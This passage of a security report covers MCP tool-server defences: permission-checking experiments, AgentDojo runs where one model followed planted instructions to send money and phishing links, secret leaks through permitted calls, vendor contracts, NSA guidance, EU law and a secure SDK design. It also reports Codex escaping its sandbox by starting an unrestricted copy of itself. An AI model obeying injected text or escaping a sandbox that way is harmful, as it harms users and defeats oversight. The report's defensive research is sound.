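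Liu built the rules into two separate programs to see whether the results depended on the architecture. One, called HCP, keeps permissions, stored data and tasks together in one runtime. The other splits the checks between a gateway and the service behind it. Liu compared both with a bare connection and with connection controls that flag suspicious descriptions, check who owns a resource and ask for approval. A script made all the calls for 18 attacks and 25 legitimate jobs, so the results don't depend on how susceptible a model is to attacks.

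| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded (of 18) | Legitimate jobs completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare connection | 18 | 25 |
| Connection controls, every approval request accepted | 11 | 24 |
| Connection controls, every approval request declined | 3, with 1 unclear | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway with the same rules | 0 | 25 |

The perfect scores in the last two rows are unsurprising, because Liu designed the attacks to break the eight rules and then tested software that enforces them. The scores do show that developers can follow the rules without a special runtime.

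Even a user who declined every approval request would have let three attacks through, because those attacks disclosed information without triggering a request. The same user would have blocked 11 of the 25 legitimate jobs. Having the description scanner block calls instead of only flagging them cut successful attacks from 11 to 9 but also stopped one more legitimate job.

Liu then removed 16 checks from HCP, one at a time. Removing the comparison with grants let six attacks succeed, more than any other removal. Some removals had no effect on the 18 attacks, but extra tests showed that they still created security gaps. For example, without the check on which resource a call actually reaches, a caller could read a note it had no right to see.

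### Live models and legitimate variation

For a less artificial test, Liu used 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel and workplace messaging. Two models, `gpt-6.1-sol` and `deepseek-v4-pro`, did the tasks while exposed to planted text meant to redirect them.

The planted text reached the GPT model in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal. DeepSeek's model, running without checks, carried out four attacks. It sent money to the attacker, posted a secret on a web page, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link. With the checks in place, it made ten calls aimed at an attacker's goal, and the two programs blocked them all. In a follow-up with three more models and 24 new tasks, none of the models attempted the attacker's goal, even without checks. The evidence that the rules stop attacks by live models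 therefore consists of ten blocked calls by one model.

The checks also interfered with legitimate tasks. In the follow-up, with no attack, the models completed 68 of 69 tasks without checks, but only 60 of 68 behind the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. In the first test, the programs blocked 40 calls unrelated to an attacker's goal. Most differed from the expected call in a date or time, title, city or channel name. The scheduling assistant could have the same problem if its grant covered a meeting called "Lunch with Sam" and the model wrote "Lunch: Sam".

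Liu checked whether the rules were blocking calls over formatting alone. Of 241 blocked calls that would have changed something, 219 differed in substance from the expected action and 15 used a tool that the expected solution didn't need. Accepting other date formats, city names and capitalisation would have let none of the 241 through. But a difference in substance isn't always a mistake. The user may not mind a different title, for example, and Liu accepts that some of the blocked calls may have been legitimate alternatives. Letting all the blocked calls through would have allowed at least four attacks to succeed.

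The grants in these tests came from the benchmark's own solutions, which showed in advance which changes each task required. A developer writing the assistant's grants by hand won't have such solutions and will have to make the grants broader. Broader grants should block legitimate work less often but also leave more room for attacks.

### Secrets that leave through permitted calls

Liu also tested the rules on software written by others: the servers from the ChainCaps research project and Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a web browser. None of these servers needed changes. A script again made the calls in an isolated network, covering 132 combinations of job and safeguard.

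Checks against grants stopped a write to a file that no grant covered. But they didn't stop the script from reading a secret and then sending it to a permitted destination. The script passed the secret as an ordinary argument, and the checks cover a message's destination but not its contents. The leak through the web reader in the scheduling example would get past them too.

Liu tried two remedies. The first, a session budget, restricts where an agent can send anything once it has read a secret. The second, pipes and sealed reads, keeps the secret from the model and gives it a handle, which is a reference to the stored data. The model can then use the handle to have the software transfer the data to a permitted destination.

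| Job | Grants alone | With a session budget | With pipes or sealed reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file that no grant covers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret and send it to a permitted destination | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Works | Refused | Works |
| Send a secret that the agent already knows | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
| Send a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |

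Pipes and sealed reads seem the better compromise because they don't interrupt unrelated work. But a sealed read also stops the agent from showing the secret to a user who is entitled to see it. For example, a scheduling assistant that can't read meeting titles can't tell the user what is on tomorrow. Every remedy also depends on someone having labelled the sensitive data correctly.

The rules also assume that the code connecting HCP or the gateway to a tool accurately describes what the tool will do. `postmark-mcp` would have passed, because it stole the emails after receiving a permitted call.

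The checks add little delay. Copying a file through a real server took 2.28 milliseconds without checks. The gateway's checks added at most 0.1 milliseconds and HCP's about 0.3, while the GPT model typically took 4.6 seconds for each request. But HCP needs more memory, because it keeps every task and log entry.

### Servers that don't check who is calling

The rule that a permission belongs to one caller matters on the server's side too. A server may, for instance, hold a token for a company's Slack account and use it for anyone who can send the server a request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this "caller identity confusion". An attacker needs no stolen password, because the server already has access and doesn't check who is making the request.

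They analysed the code of 6,137 open-source servers by tracing each tool call to the point where it touched something sensitive, such as a file or a system command. When they couldn't tell from the code whether a check would apply, they ran the tool. They judged 2,846 servers (46.4%) insecure.

In Huang and colleagues' breakdown, only 242 servers, about 4%, authorise once and reuse the stored result for every caller, so the figure above is not the share of servers that do this. Another 1,279 don't check at all, and 1,639 check while running but rely on state held in memory or apply the checks inconsistently. Some servers fall into more than one group. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that most servers rely on a lasting authorisation, but the two groups with stored state together make up less than a third of the total.

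The 46.4% figure also does not measure how many servers strangers can exploit, because an attacker must be able to reach the server, and many local servers accept messages only from the program that started them. In a hand-checked sample, the analysis missed between 8% and 10% of authorisation checks.

Huang and colleagues found that eight of 87 popular MCP projects had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server's machine. Maintainers of two of these projects said that others had already reported similar flaws, and at least one project has released a fix.

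Huang and colleagues recommend that servers tie each authorisation to one caller and one session. Their sample code does this by comparing a stored client name with the name the caller gives, which is weak if callers can choose their own names. Liu points out that the client information in an MCP request only describes the client and doesn't prove its identity. Since MCP no longer has protocol-level sessions, servers have to verify the caller on each request.

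### Checks outside the agent's own process

A check can also fail because the agent bypasses it. Most safety libraries run inside the same process as the agent, so code in that process can skip the library, replace its functions or change a "no" to a "yes". *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) therefore moves the checks into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary programs can't alter.

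The danger is greatest for agents that can run code. For example, in Forever Security's tests, Codex bypassed its sandbox by starting an unrestricted copy of itself. A scheduling assistant that can only call a calendar and a web reader has no obvious way to rewrite its host, although a malicious local server running under the same account might be able to do so.

Son built the design into Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox and can reach tools only through functions that the kernel provides. For each call, the kernel:

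- checks the format of the request
- compares the agent's trust level with the level that the tool requires
- limits how often the agent can call the tool
- searches the arguments for known attack phrases
- asks a language model whether the action is dangerous
- applies 12 fixed rules, such as a ban on certain system files

It logs the decision, and if the language model is unavailable, it refuses every call.

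On 101 sample calls, the kernel blocked 30 of 37 dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it blocked 10 of the dangerous calls, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.789 to 0.357. Son wrote and labelled the samples, and no outside team has tried to defeat the system. The language model takes about 358 milliseconds per call, which limits the system to roughly three calls a second. The other checks together take 11.3 microseconds.

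So an agent can't skip the check, but the check misses about one dangerous call in five and doesn't yet cover every route. Son listed 59 routes by which a program can reach the system. Of these, 43 go through the kernel's checks, ten need no check, and six, including `fetch`, reach data or the network unchecked. An earlier version of the paper claimed complete coverage of 123 routes, but Son has withdrawn that claim.

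Anima OS can't yet connect to outside servers over the web, so the scheduling assistant couldn't use its calendar server there. Developers who don't want to change operating systems can apply the principle by putting the checks in a separate gateway and blocking every route around it.

### Coverage and adoption

| Design | Admission | Exposure | Call approval | Credential scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
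| Signed statements (Metere) | Yes, for remote servers | No | By tool name | No |
| Grants for each call (Liu) | No | Optional, by hiding tools the caller may not use | By caller, operation and resource | No |
| Caller checks in the server (Huang and colleagues) | No | No | By caller | No, but they limit who can use the server's credentials |
| Checks in the kernel (Son) | No | No | By fixed rules and a model's judgement | No |

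None of the designs narrows the token itself.

There is no sign that anyone outside the authors' projects has adopted HCP or the kernel design. Metere reports that the admission check runs in production in both versions of Enclawed, but names no other host that uses it and no outside operator that publishes a statement. Metere does thank people at two other companies for help with the text and the tests.

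Metere has also proposed the design as an addition to MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, from June 2026, lists it as a draft for discussion, with Metere's consulting firm as its champion. The group discussing it vets proposals and passes them on, according to Model Context Protocol, so a place on its agenda is not an endorsement. In late November 2026, the design was not among the accepted or final proposals in MCP's index.

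## What contracts, government guidance and law say about responsibility

If the scheduling assistant leaks a client's meetings through a tool server and everyone involved denies responsibility, they may mean different things by the word. Someone can be responsible because they could decide which server to use, because they agreed in a contract to bear the loss, or because the law gave them a duty.

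In most of the cases so far, the developer could decide which servers the agent may use. Contracts and law can assign responsibility differently. A model company that could block a known malicious server may not be liable for failing to do so, and a developer may have duties to people with whom it has no contract.

### Who bears the loss under the vendors' terms

Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and running agents. In *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*, Microsoft tells Foundry customers that it doesn't test or verify remote servers and accepts no responsibility for their use, the same disclaimer it gives users of its Agent Framework. Customers are responsible for the data they share with outside services and for any charges.

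Microsoft's sample code helps developers act on this. The Python sample requires approval for every call, prints the tool's name and arguments, and treats any answer except "y" as a refusal. The C# sample also rejects calls from a server whose label it doesn't recognise. A developer who copies either sample starts with a working check, unlike one who copies OpenAI's quickstart.

OpenAI's contract with customers, the May 2025 edition of its Services Agreement, says OpenAI isn't liable for third-party services or any other "non-OpenAI services", and this exclusion covers security failures. If an outsider sues OpenAI over a customer's application, the customer must cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. This obligation is exempt from the agreement's usual limit on each side's liability, which is the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the client in the example sued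 both OpenAI and the developer, the developer could end up paying for both.

OpenAI has since replaced that edition. The current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas quotes a 2026 copy that still contains the exclusion for third-party services, but other clauses may have changed.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly exclude responsibility for features that third parties provide through its services, and give no warranty on third-party products or interfaces. Customers must indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims about the customers' inputs or about use that breaks certain Anthropic rules. As written, this indemnity is narrower than OpenAI's, which covers any claim related to the customer's application.

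The difference may be small in practice, because Anthropic defines inputs as whatever the customer or its users submit to the service, and the developer's program submits tool descriptions and results to the model. Read literally, this definition makes the hidden instruction on the conference page the customer's input, even though a stranger wrote it. An arbitrator might reject that reading, but it would be risky for a developer to rely on that.

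OpenAI publishes its Agents SDK under the open-source MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software, but they get it "as is", with no warranty and no claim against the authors for damages. The licence doesn't mention tool servers. OpenAI's other terms also apply when people use the SDK with its paid models. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, an open-source licence can give customers extra rights over downloaded software, but the main agreement's limits on liability still apply to that software.

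| Terms | Third-party tool servers | Limit on the vendor's liability | Claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Foundry documentation | Not tested or verified, no responsibility accepted | Not covered in the documentation | Not covered in the documentation |
| OpenAI's Services Agreement (May 2025) | No liability, including for security failures | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Outsiders' claims about its applications, its content or use that breaks the agreement |
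| Anthropic's Commercial Terms | No responsibility and no warranty | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Outsiders' claims about its inputs or use that breaks certain rules |
| MIT licence | Not mentioned | No liability at all | None |

In return, OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend customers against some intellectual property claims, but neither offers to cover claims over data stolen through a third-party server. For services still in beta, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, so developers may want to check whether a tool feature is in beta before relying on it.

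OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. One developer reported that the Responses API ran calls that should have waited for approval when the list of exempt tools was empty. If that happened, the customer could argue that OpenAI had broken the contract. A developer surprised that the JavaScript SDK's approval setting defaults to `'never'` would have no such argument, because OpenAI documents that default.

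### Terms for users and server operators

The same *Service terms* leave some decisions to ChatGPT users. OpenAI says it doesn't verify third-party ChatGPT apps. It may review or remove them but isn't obliged to, and it tells users to enable an app only if they trust the service behind it and have read that service's terms and privacy policy. People who use Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, are responsible for what the agents do and for overseeing them appropriately. This responsibility is reasonable when the user watches an agent buy a train ticket, but less so when the agent works overnight.

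OpenAI also has a contract, the *App Developer Terms*, with anyone who builds a ChatGPT app that connects through an MCP server. Listing the calendar server in a Responses API request doesn't bind the calendar company to those terms, so any promises about the data would have to come from the calendar company's own terms.

These are all agreements between particular parties. Microsoft disclaims responsibility "to you or others" for remote servers, but the client whose meetings leaked never agreed to that. The client's rights therefore depend on the law, though the disclaimer may affect what Microsoft's customer can recover.

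### What the NSA asks for

On 20 May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*, an information sheet with advice for anyone who adopts the protocol. The agency wrote it as part of its work protecting national security systems, the Department of War and defence contractors, but allows wider distribution. The sheet creates no legal duties of its own, and the NSA provides it "as is" and without warranties.

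The NSA doesn't divide its advice strictly between developers and operators. It explains that some recommendations are meant for people who build MCP clients or servers, but that organisations can add most of them from outside, for example with a proxy or a sandbox. Roughly, it asks developers to:

- check every tool call's inputs against a defined format, the expected range and the context in which the tool will use them
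- refuse to pass a parameter on to another component if its source is unclear
- run each tool in a sandbox with no more access than it needs
- sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't alter or replay them
- treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if someone has vetted the tool
- log each call with its exact parameters and the identities involved

It asks organisations that run MCP software to:

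- choose maintained projects, since many popular servers no longer have active maintainers
- apply their strictest code review to server projects, if they have a review process
- keep tools that handle public data apart from tools that handle sensitive data
- filter outgoing connections
- keep an inventory of every agent and tool, with versions and known problems
- scan their networks for servers that nobody approved or that accept callers without a login

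Most of these concern how people build and run a server once they have chosen it. The NSA comes closest to addressing the admission decision when it tells organisations to pick supported projects, and to be cautious about agents that discover tools on their own unless something verifies where the tools came from. It doesn't ask SDK makers to block unfamiliar servers. In its summary, it does call for secure-by-default behaviour, which it expects to come from careful implementation, better coding, clearer specifications and testing tools. That work would fall to both protocol authors and everyone who writes MCP software.

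The sheet's recommendations don't fully cover servers that change after approval. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without anyone being asked. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server presented a harmless description at installation, switched to a malicious one after its second use, and got a client to leak WhatsApp messages. Yet none of the nine recommendations is for a host to ask again when a tool's description changes. The inventory would record a new version of a local package but not new text from a remote server.

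The NSA advises running servers locally where possible, and always preferring this for private data. This is safe only in combination with its advice on sandboxes. Microsoft and OpenAI instead recommend servers that the service provider hosts. Their advice is probably better for the scheduling assistant if the calendar company already stores the meetings. The NSA's advice is better for a database that has always been kept on site.

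### An industry paper and an individual's draft

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff from Anthropic, Google, IBM and Amazon. The group's governing board approved the paper on 8 January, although it is still labelled "Draft". The paper sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and does not cover legal requirements.

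The Coalition for Secure AI is more specific than the NSA about who may choose a server. It says organisations "must" keep allowlists of approved servers with documented security reviews, verify signatures before installing anything, and prevent unverified code from running. Organisations that can't accept the risk of a dangerous call can also lock the host's settings so that ordinary users can't turn off confirmation prompts. Server developers "must" sign their code and list its components.

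A large bank could do much of this, but a lone developer couldn't. Even the bank would struggle to meet the coalition's demand that servers run in special hardware that proves which code is running, because an outside calendar company, for example, chooses its own hardware. The coalition names security staff and developers as its main readers and the protocol's maintainers as a "longer term" audience. Several contributors work for companies that make agent SDKs, which may explain why most of the work falls to those companies' customers. The paper does warn against relying on users alone.

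*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) offers a third set of advice. It is an Internet-Draft, a text proposed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. One person submitted it, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. Internet-Drafts last at most six months, and this version was due to expire on 3 December 2026. Its rules therefore bind nobody, even where they use a capitalised "MUST", though they may still be good engineering.

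The most useful one concerns servers that fetch web addresses, like the assistant's web reader. An injected instruction could make the web reader open an address that only its own machine can reach, such as the internal service that gives a cloud computer its credentials. Syed says the server must check the IP address when it connects, because an attacker can point a domain name at a harmless address during an earlier check and change it afterwards. Servers also shouldn't follow redirects by default. Operators should limit outgoing connections and restrict what a server can do if it handles outside content.

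The MCP specification has several binding security requirements, including the rule that clients must treat annotations from untrusted servers as untrusted, so Syed goes too far in claiming that it has none. Like the NSA, Syed mostly gives advice that applies after someone has admitted a server.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) is probably the law that bears most directly on SDK defaults. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network and are supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The Act can also cover free products. Most duties fall on the "manufacturer", the person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

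Two of these duties matter most here. Under Annex I, manufacturers must ship products with a secure default configuration, where applicable and based on a risk assessment. They can agree otherwise with a business customer only for a tailor-made product. Under Article 13(5), they must exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that these don't compromise the product's security.

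The act's introductory recitals suggest that due diligence can include checking that a component conforms to the act, that it gets regular security updates and that public databases list no vulnerabilities in it, or carrying out further tests. How thorough the checks should be depends on the risk. Looking up known vulnerabilities would not have caught `postmark-mcp` before Koi exposed it, but a test that sent an email and examined what left the machine could have.

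The act doesn't mention AI agents or MCP, so its application to them is a matter of interpretation. The likely results are:

| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An SDK that a company sells | Yes | The act covers software components sold separately |
| A free SDK that leads developers to the company's paid service | Probably | The recitals treat earning money from other services through a software platform as a sign of commercial activity |
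| A free SDK that a foundation supports | Probably only under the lighter rules for stewards | The foundation supports the software but doesn't sell it |
| A hobbyist's free tool server | Probably not | There is no commercial activity |
| A finished agent sold as a program to install | Yes | It is a commercial software product |
| An agent offered only as a website | Probably not | The act covers online processing mainly as part of a product |
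| An agent that a company builds for its own staff | Probably not | The company doesn't supply it to anyone else |

Free SDKs from model companies are the hardest to classify. OpenAI's Agents SDK is free and works with other companies' models, so it resembles ordinary open-source software, but it also brings customers to OpenAI's paid API. The recitals exclude open-source software that its manufacturer doesn't monetise, so a regulator would have to decide whether selling access to the models counts as monetising the SDK. It plausibly does, though OpenAI could fairly argue otherwise.

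If the act covers the SDK, a regulator could ask whether the JavaScript SDK has a "secure default configuration", since it runs every call on a hosted server while the Responses API holds the same calls for approval. OpenAI could answer that an SDK is a component and that developers must make the finished product secure. The act partly supports that answer, because the company that sells the finished agent has its own duties. But the act also requires component manufacturers to provide a secure default, so pointing to the developer's responsibility may not be enough.

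### Stewards and remote servers

The official MCP SDKs, whose launch code caused the 2026 dispute, now belong to a project under the Linux Foundation. That probably makes the foundation their "open-source software steward", the act's term for an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some problems. It doesn't have to ship a secure default, and regulators can't fine it under the act. The maintainers' security policy, which includes a line about using stdio with caution, may partly meet the requirement for a documented policy.

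A company selling the scheduling assistant as a desktop program would therefore have to deal with the unsafe launch itself. As the manufacturer, it would have to examine both the MCP SDK and a bundled web reader as components.

Under the act, the calendar server is probably neither a component nor part of the product's own online processing, because the manufacturer doesn't install it and another company designs and runs it. The manufacturer should still assess the risk of connecting to it. If users can add servers themselves, the manufacturer can hardly examine each one in advance, but it controls what happens by default when a user adds one.

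### Which duties apply now

Under the timetable that the EU adopted with the act, only part of it applies in December 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including secure defaults and due diligence |

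A manufacturer doesn't yet have to ship a secure default under the act. Products on the market before December 2027 will need to meet that requirement only if someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty covers those older products too. If attackers exploited a flaw like LiteLLM's today, a manufacturer covered by the act would have to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller report within 72 hours.

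A manufacturer that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor can't avoid the fine by making its customers accept a disclaimer.

Victims may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. It could apply if an agent wiped someone's family photos, but probably not if it leaked work meetings, so the client in the example would have to rely on other law, such as data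 protection or negligence.

### No ruling to go by

Neither the NSA nor Syed cites a court judgment or a regulator's decision about a harmful tool server. They weren't surveying case law, so such a decision may exist, but no well-known ruling settles how a developer, an SDK maker and a server operator should share the loss.

The vendors' contracts make such a ruling less likely. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Anthropic's contract both require customers to take most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. If a developer blamed an unsafe default, nobody else might learn why the developer won or lost. The client whose meetings leaked signed neither contract and could go to court, so a public ruling is more likely in a case brought by someone in that position.

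## What an SDK that is secure by default would require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a secure default configuration, but it doesn't explain what that would mean for an agent SDK. The cases covered so far allow a fairly specific answer. In several of them, the host started a server from an entry the developer hadn't written. A logged-in user wrote the entry at Letta, the author of a downloaded project wrote it in Codex, and the agent itself wrote it in Windsurf. With `postmark-mcp`, people chose a server that worked properly and later turned malicious. In Microsoft's draft gateway, an empty list of allowed tools permits every tool. In most SDKs, a tool call runs as soon as the model makes it.

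*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common that last default is by examining the source code of 41 popular open-source programs that connect to MCP servers. None of the 16 agent SDKs has an approval step unless the developer sets one up, and 16 of the 25 finished applications also have none by default. From a sample of the official MCP Registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools (those that can irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands) have no confirmation step of their own. One server's developer left its confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". SDK maintainers usually expect the application developer to add the check, but the developer may not know this.

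### Records that the agent can't change

An SDK should refuse to connect to any server that has no approval record. The record should state the server's exact address or start command, who approved it and why. This rule would have stopped Codex from starting a downloaded project's servers, because the user had approved only the project's folder, not its servers. The rule has to cover every way of connecting, unlike smolagents' trust flag, which a developer can accidentally bypass by using `MCPClient`.

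Checking each command against a record in a reviewed file also avoids the main problem with OX Security's proposals for MCP's own SDKs, which is that an SDK has no way to determine whether the developer or a stranger wrote a command. If a visitor to a hosted agent builder typed a command into a form and the application passed it on, the SDK would refuse to run it because it matched no record. This would have protected Letta and LangFlow, as well as Flowise, where a filter on launch programs wasn't enough. For products meant to let users add their own local servers, the SDK could offer a separate function, with a name like `run_unreviewed_command`, that always uses a sandbox. A reviewer could find every use of it with a text search.

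The file that holds the records has to be somewhere the agent can't write, or none of this helps. Reading the file only at startup would have prevented the attack on Windsurf, but not Forever Security's attack on Codex, in which the new server also loads in later sessions. In production, the SDK can check whether its own account can change the file and refuse to run if so. That check would fail constantly on a laptop, where the developer needs to edit the file, so a sandbox has to stop the agent's tools from writing to it there.

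### Isolation and credentials

The record controls which program starts, but a program approved by mistake can still do harm. A local server should therefore run in a sandbox, with access only to the folders, network addresses and environment variables listed in its record. The look-alike web reader from the scheduling example could then have copied little, and the server in Hugging Face's sample would not have received all of the developer's keys. If no sandbox is available, the SDK should refuse to start the server, as LangBot does.

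For a remote server, the closest equivalent is a token with narrow permissions. Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance recommends that clients start with a few low-risk permissions, or scopes, and request more when the agent first attempts something that needs them. It lists catch-all scopes such as `full-access` as a common mistake. MCP's authorisation rules are looser, but an SDK could request only the scopes in the record. The developer would still have to know which scopes the application needs, and some services offer only broad scopes, as OpenAI's Gmail connector showed.

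### Tools by name

The record should also name the tools the application needs, and the SDK should hide the rest from the model. If the record lists tools by name instead of using a wildcard for the whole server, the model can't use a tool that the server adds later until a developer lists it.

Writing the list takes little work for a typical server, because the developer would read eight tool descriptions and copy some of the names. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found a median of eight tools. About one server in twenty had more than 46, and the largest had 300.

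The SDK should also store a fingerprint of each listed tool and withhold the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches, because a tool's description can change while its name stays the same. This would catch a rug pull that rewrites a description. The `postmark-mcp` rug pull changed only the code, so to stop one like it, the record must also pin the package's version.

### A sketch of the interface

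The following pseudocode puts these rules together for a hypothetical local server called `tracker`, which gives an agent access to a company's bug reports.

```python
tracker = Record(
    name="tracker",
    launch=["npx", "tracker-mcp@3.2.0"],
    env=["TRACKER_TOKEN"],
    network=["api.tracker.example"],
    tools={"search_issues": "read", "read_issue": "read",
           "add_comment": "write", "set_label": "write"},
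)

def connect(record):
    require(record in reviewed_records())
    server = sandbox.start(record.launch, record.env, record.network)
    for tool in server.list_tools():
        if tool.name in record.tools:
            if fingerprint(tool) == approved_fingerprint(record, tool):
                server.usable.add(tool.name)
            else:
                hold_for_review(record, tool)
    return server

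def call(server, record, name, args):
    require(name in server.usable)
    require(record.tools[name] == "read" or ask_reviewer(name, args))
    return server.call(name, args)
```

The developer writes only the record at the top, and the SDK provides the two functions. Before it starts anything, `connect` looks for the record among those that somebody has reviewed. It then shows the model only the tools in `usable`. `call` checks that set again, in case the model names a tool it wasn't shown, and asks a reviewer about anything that isn't marked "read".

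The sketch depends heavily on `require`, which continues only if the answer is a clear yes and refuses after a "no", a timeout or a crash in the check. Microsoft's draft gateway does not meet this standard when its vulnerability lookup fails. An empty tool list is also safe in the sketch, since it leaves the model with no tools.

`require` also logs each decision, with the record, the tool and the arguments. The log helps people investigate an attack, though it doesn't stop one. For example, companies that had installed `postmark-mcp` needed to find out whether they had ever run version 1.0.16. That release reported the wrong version to hosts, so the logged version has to come from the package that the host launched.

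### Ninety tools, four of them needed

Suppose `tracker` offers 90 tools, and the application needs the four in the record to sort incoming bug reports. Version 3.3.0 then adds a tool, `export_issues`, and rewrites the description of `search_issues`.

The record fixes version 3.2.0, so a new release has no effect until a developer changes the version number. The record then no longer matches the reviewed one, and `connect` blocks the connection until someone approves the change. The reviewer might confirm that the release comes from the usual publisher and approve it without reading the 91 tool descriptions. Which tools the model can then call depends on how the developer has permitted them.

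| Permission | Callable before the update | Callable after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-server wildcard | 90 | 91, including `export_issues` |
| List of four names | 4 | 4, one with a description that nobody has reviewed |
| List of four names with fingerprints | 4 | 3, until someone approves the new description |

Most of the benefit comes from listing the allowed tools by name. Under the wildcard, the model could already call 86 tools the application didn't need, so the new tool adds little risk. The fingerprint removes only one more tool, but it matters because a poisoned description can influence everything the model does. The new text for `search_issues` could tell the model to paste private bug reports into public comments using `add_comment`, which the developer had approved.

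Reviews should also be fairly rare, because the SDK compares fingerprints only for listed tools. If an update rewrites one of the original 90 tool descriptions at random, there is about a 1 in 22 chance that it belongs to one of the four listed tools. If the host fingerprinted the whole server, every such update would trigger a review.

The drawback is that an application for sorting bug reports can't search them until someone has read a paragraph of text. If the update arrives on a Friday evening, search could be unavailable all weekend. With a pinned package, the developer can avoid this by reviewing the tools before deploying the new version. A remote server has no version to pin, so the change would come unannounced.

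A less strict SDK might keep the tool available but show the model the old description, provided the parameters hadn't changed. The model wouldn't see the new text, but the tool might no longer match the old description.

### Labels that the server writes

In the sketch, the developer marks each tool "read" or "write", but MCP servers can already label their tools with annotations, which Model Context Protocol defines. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing. `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite things instead of only adding to them. `openWorldHint` marks one that deals with outside parties such as websites, and `idempotentHint` marks one where repeating a call has no further effect. Where a label is missing, clients should assume that the tool makes destructive changes and reaches the outside world.

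A host can use these labels to decide when to ask a person. Codex's command-line version, for example, skips the question for tools that the server describes as safe. But if a read-only label is enough to avoid the question, a malicious server only has to add the label. When the maintainers discussed the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". The maintainers compromised on a rule that clients must distrust annotations from untrusted servers, so nobody can use the labels to decide whether to trust a server.

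An SDK can still use an unknown server's labels to add caution. If the server marks a tool as destructive, the SDK can ask for approval, and a dishonest server could at worst annoy the user with unnecessary requests. A label that would remove a check should count only once the developer has confirmed it and copied it into the record. The tool's fingerprint should also cover its annotations, so that the server can't change them later without being detected.

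Honest servers often don't supply labels anyway. In the random sample of working servers, 58.8% of the tools had none, and each server labelled either all of its tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), which reports a much larger count limited to remote servers, found that labels were widely used but too coarse to tell a program most of what it would need to know to recover from a failed task. Hosts also tend to ignore labels. Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues studied.

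Even an accurate label can mislead, because it describes only one tool. The assistant's web reader changes nothing, but it can leak the user's meetings through the addresses it opens, so the developer should mark it as a tool that sends data. Similarly, according to Model Context Protocol, the danger of a tool for searching emails depends on which other tools the agent can use. Developers should avoid the combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The scheduling assistant has all three with just two servers. If developers recorded these properties for each tool, the SDK could warn them about the combination before the agent called any tool.

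### Approval by default

Calls that write or send should wait for a decision from outside the model. Yao and colleagues tested agents without this safeguard by asking them to delete an old note from a list that also contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records. Four of the five inexpensive models followed the planted instruction in 479 of 960 runs through four SDKs with default settings, and the fifth never did. In some of the tests, the server deleted a note only if the call included `confirm=true`. The models often added this even when the planted text didn't mention it, so a confirmation that the model can give provides very little protection.

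The Claude Agent SDK's refusal of unapproved calls, which Anthropic's *permission modes* confirms for recent versions, shows that a stricter default is workable.

Yao and colleagues also estimated the effect of changing the default. They paired the destructive tools in their sample with each of the 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the combinations had no enforced approval. This figure gives every application equal weight, however many users it has. Adding seven closed-source products lowered it to 47.5%. If every application asked for approval of any tool that the server hadn't labelled as safe, the share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also have to answer far more unnecessary questions, because the share of tools triggering a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% among those that had looked destructive but turned out not to be.

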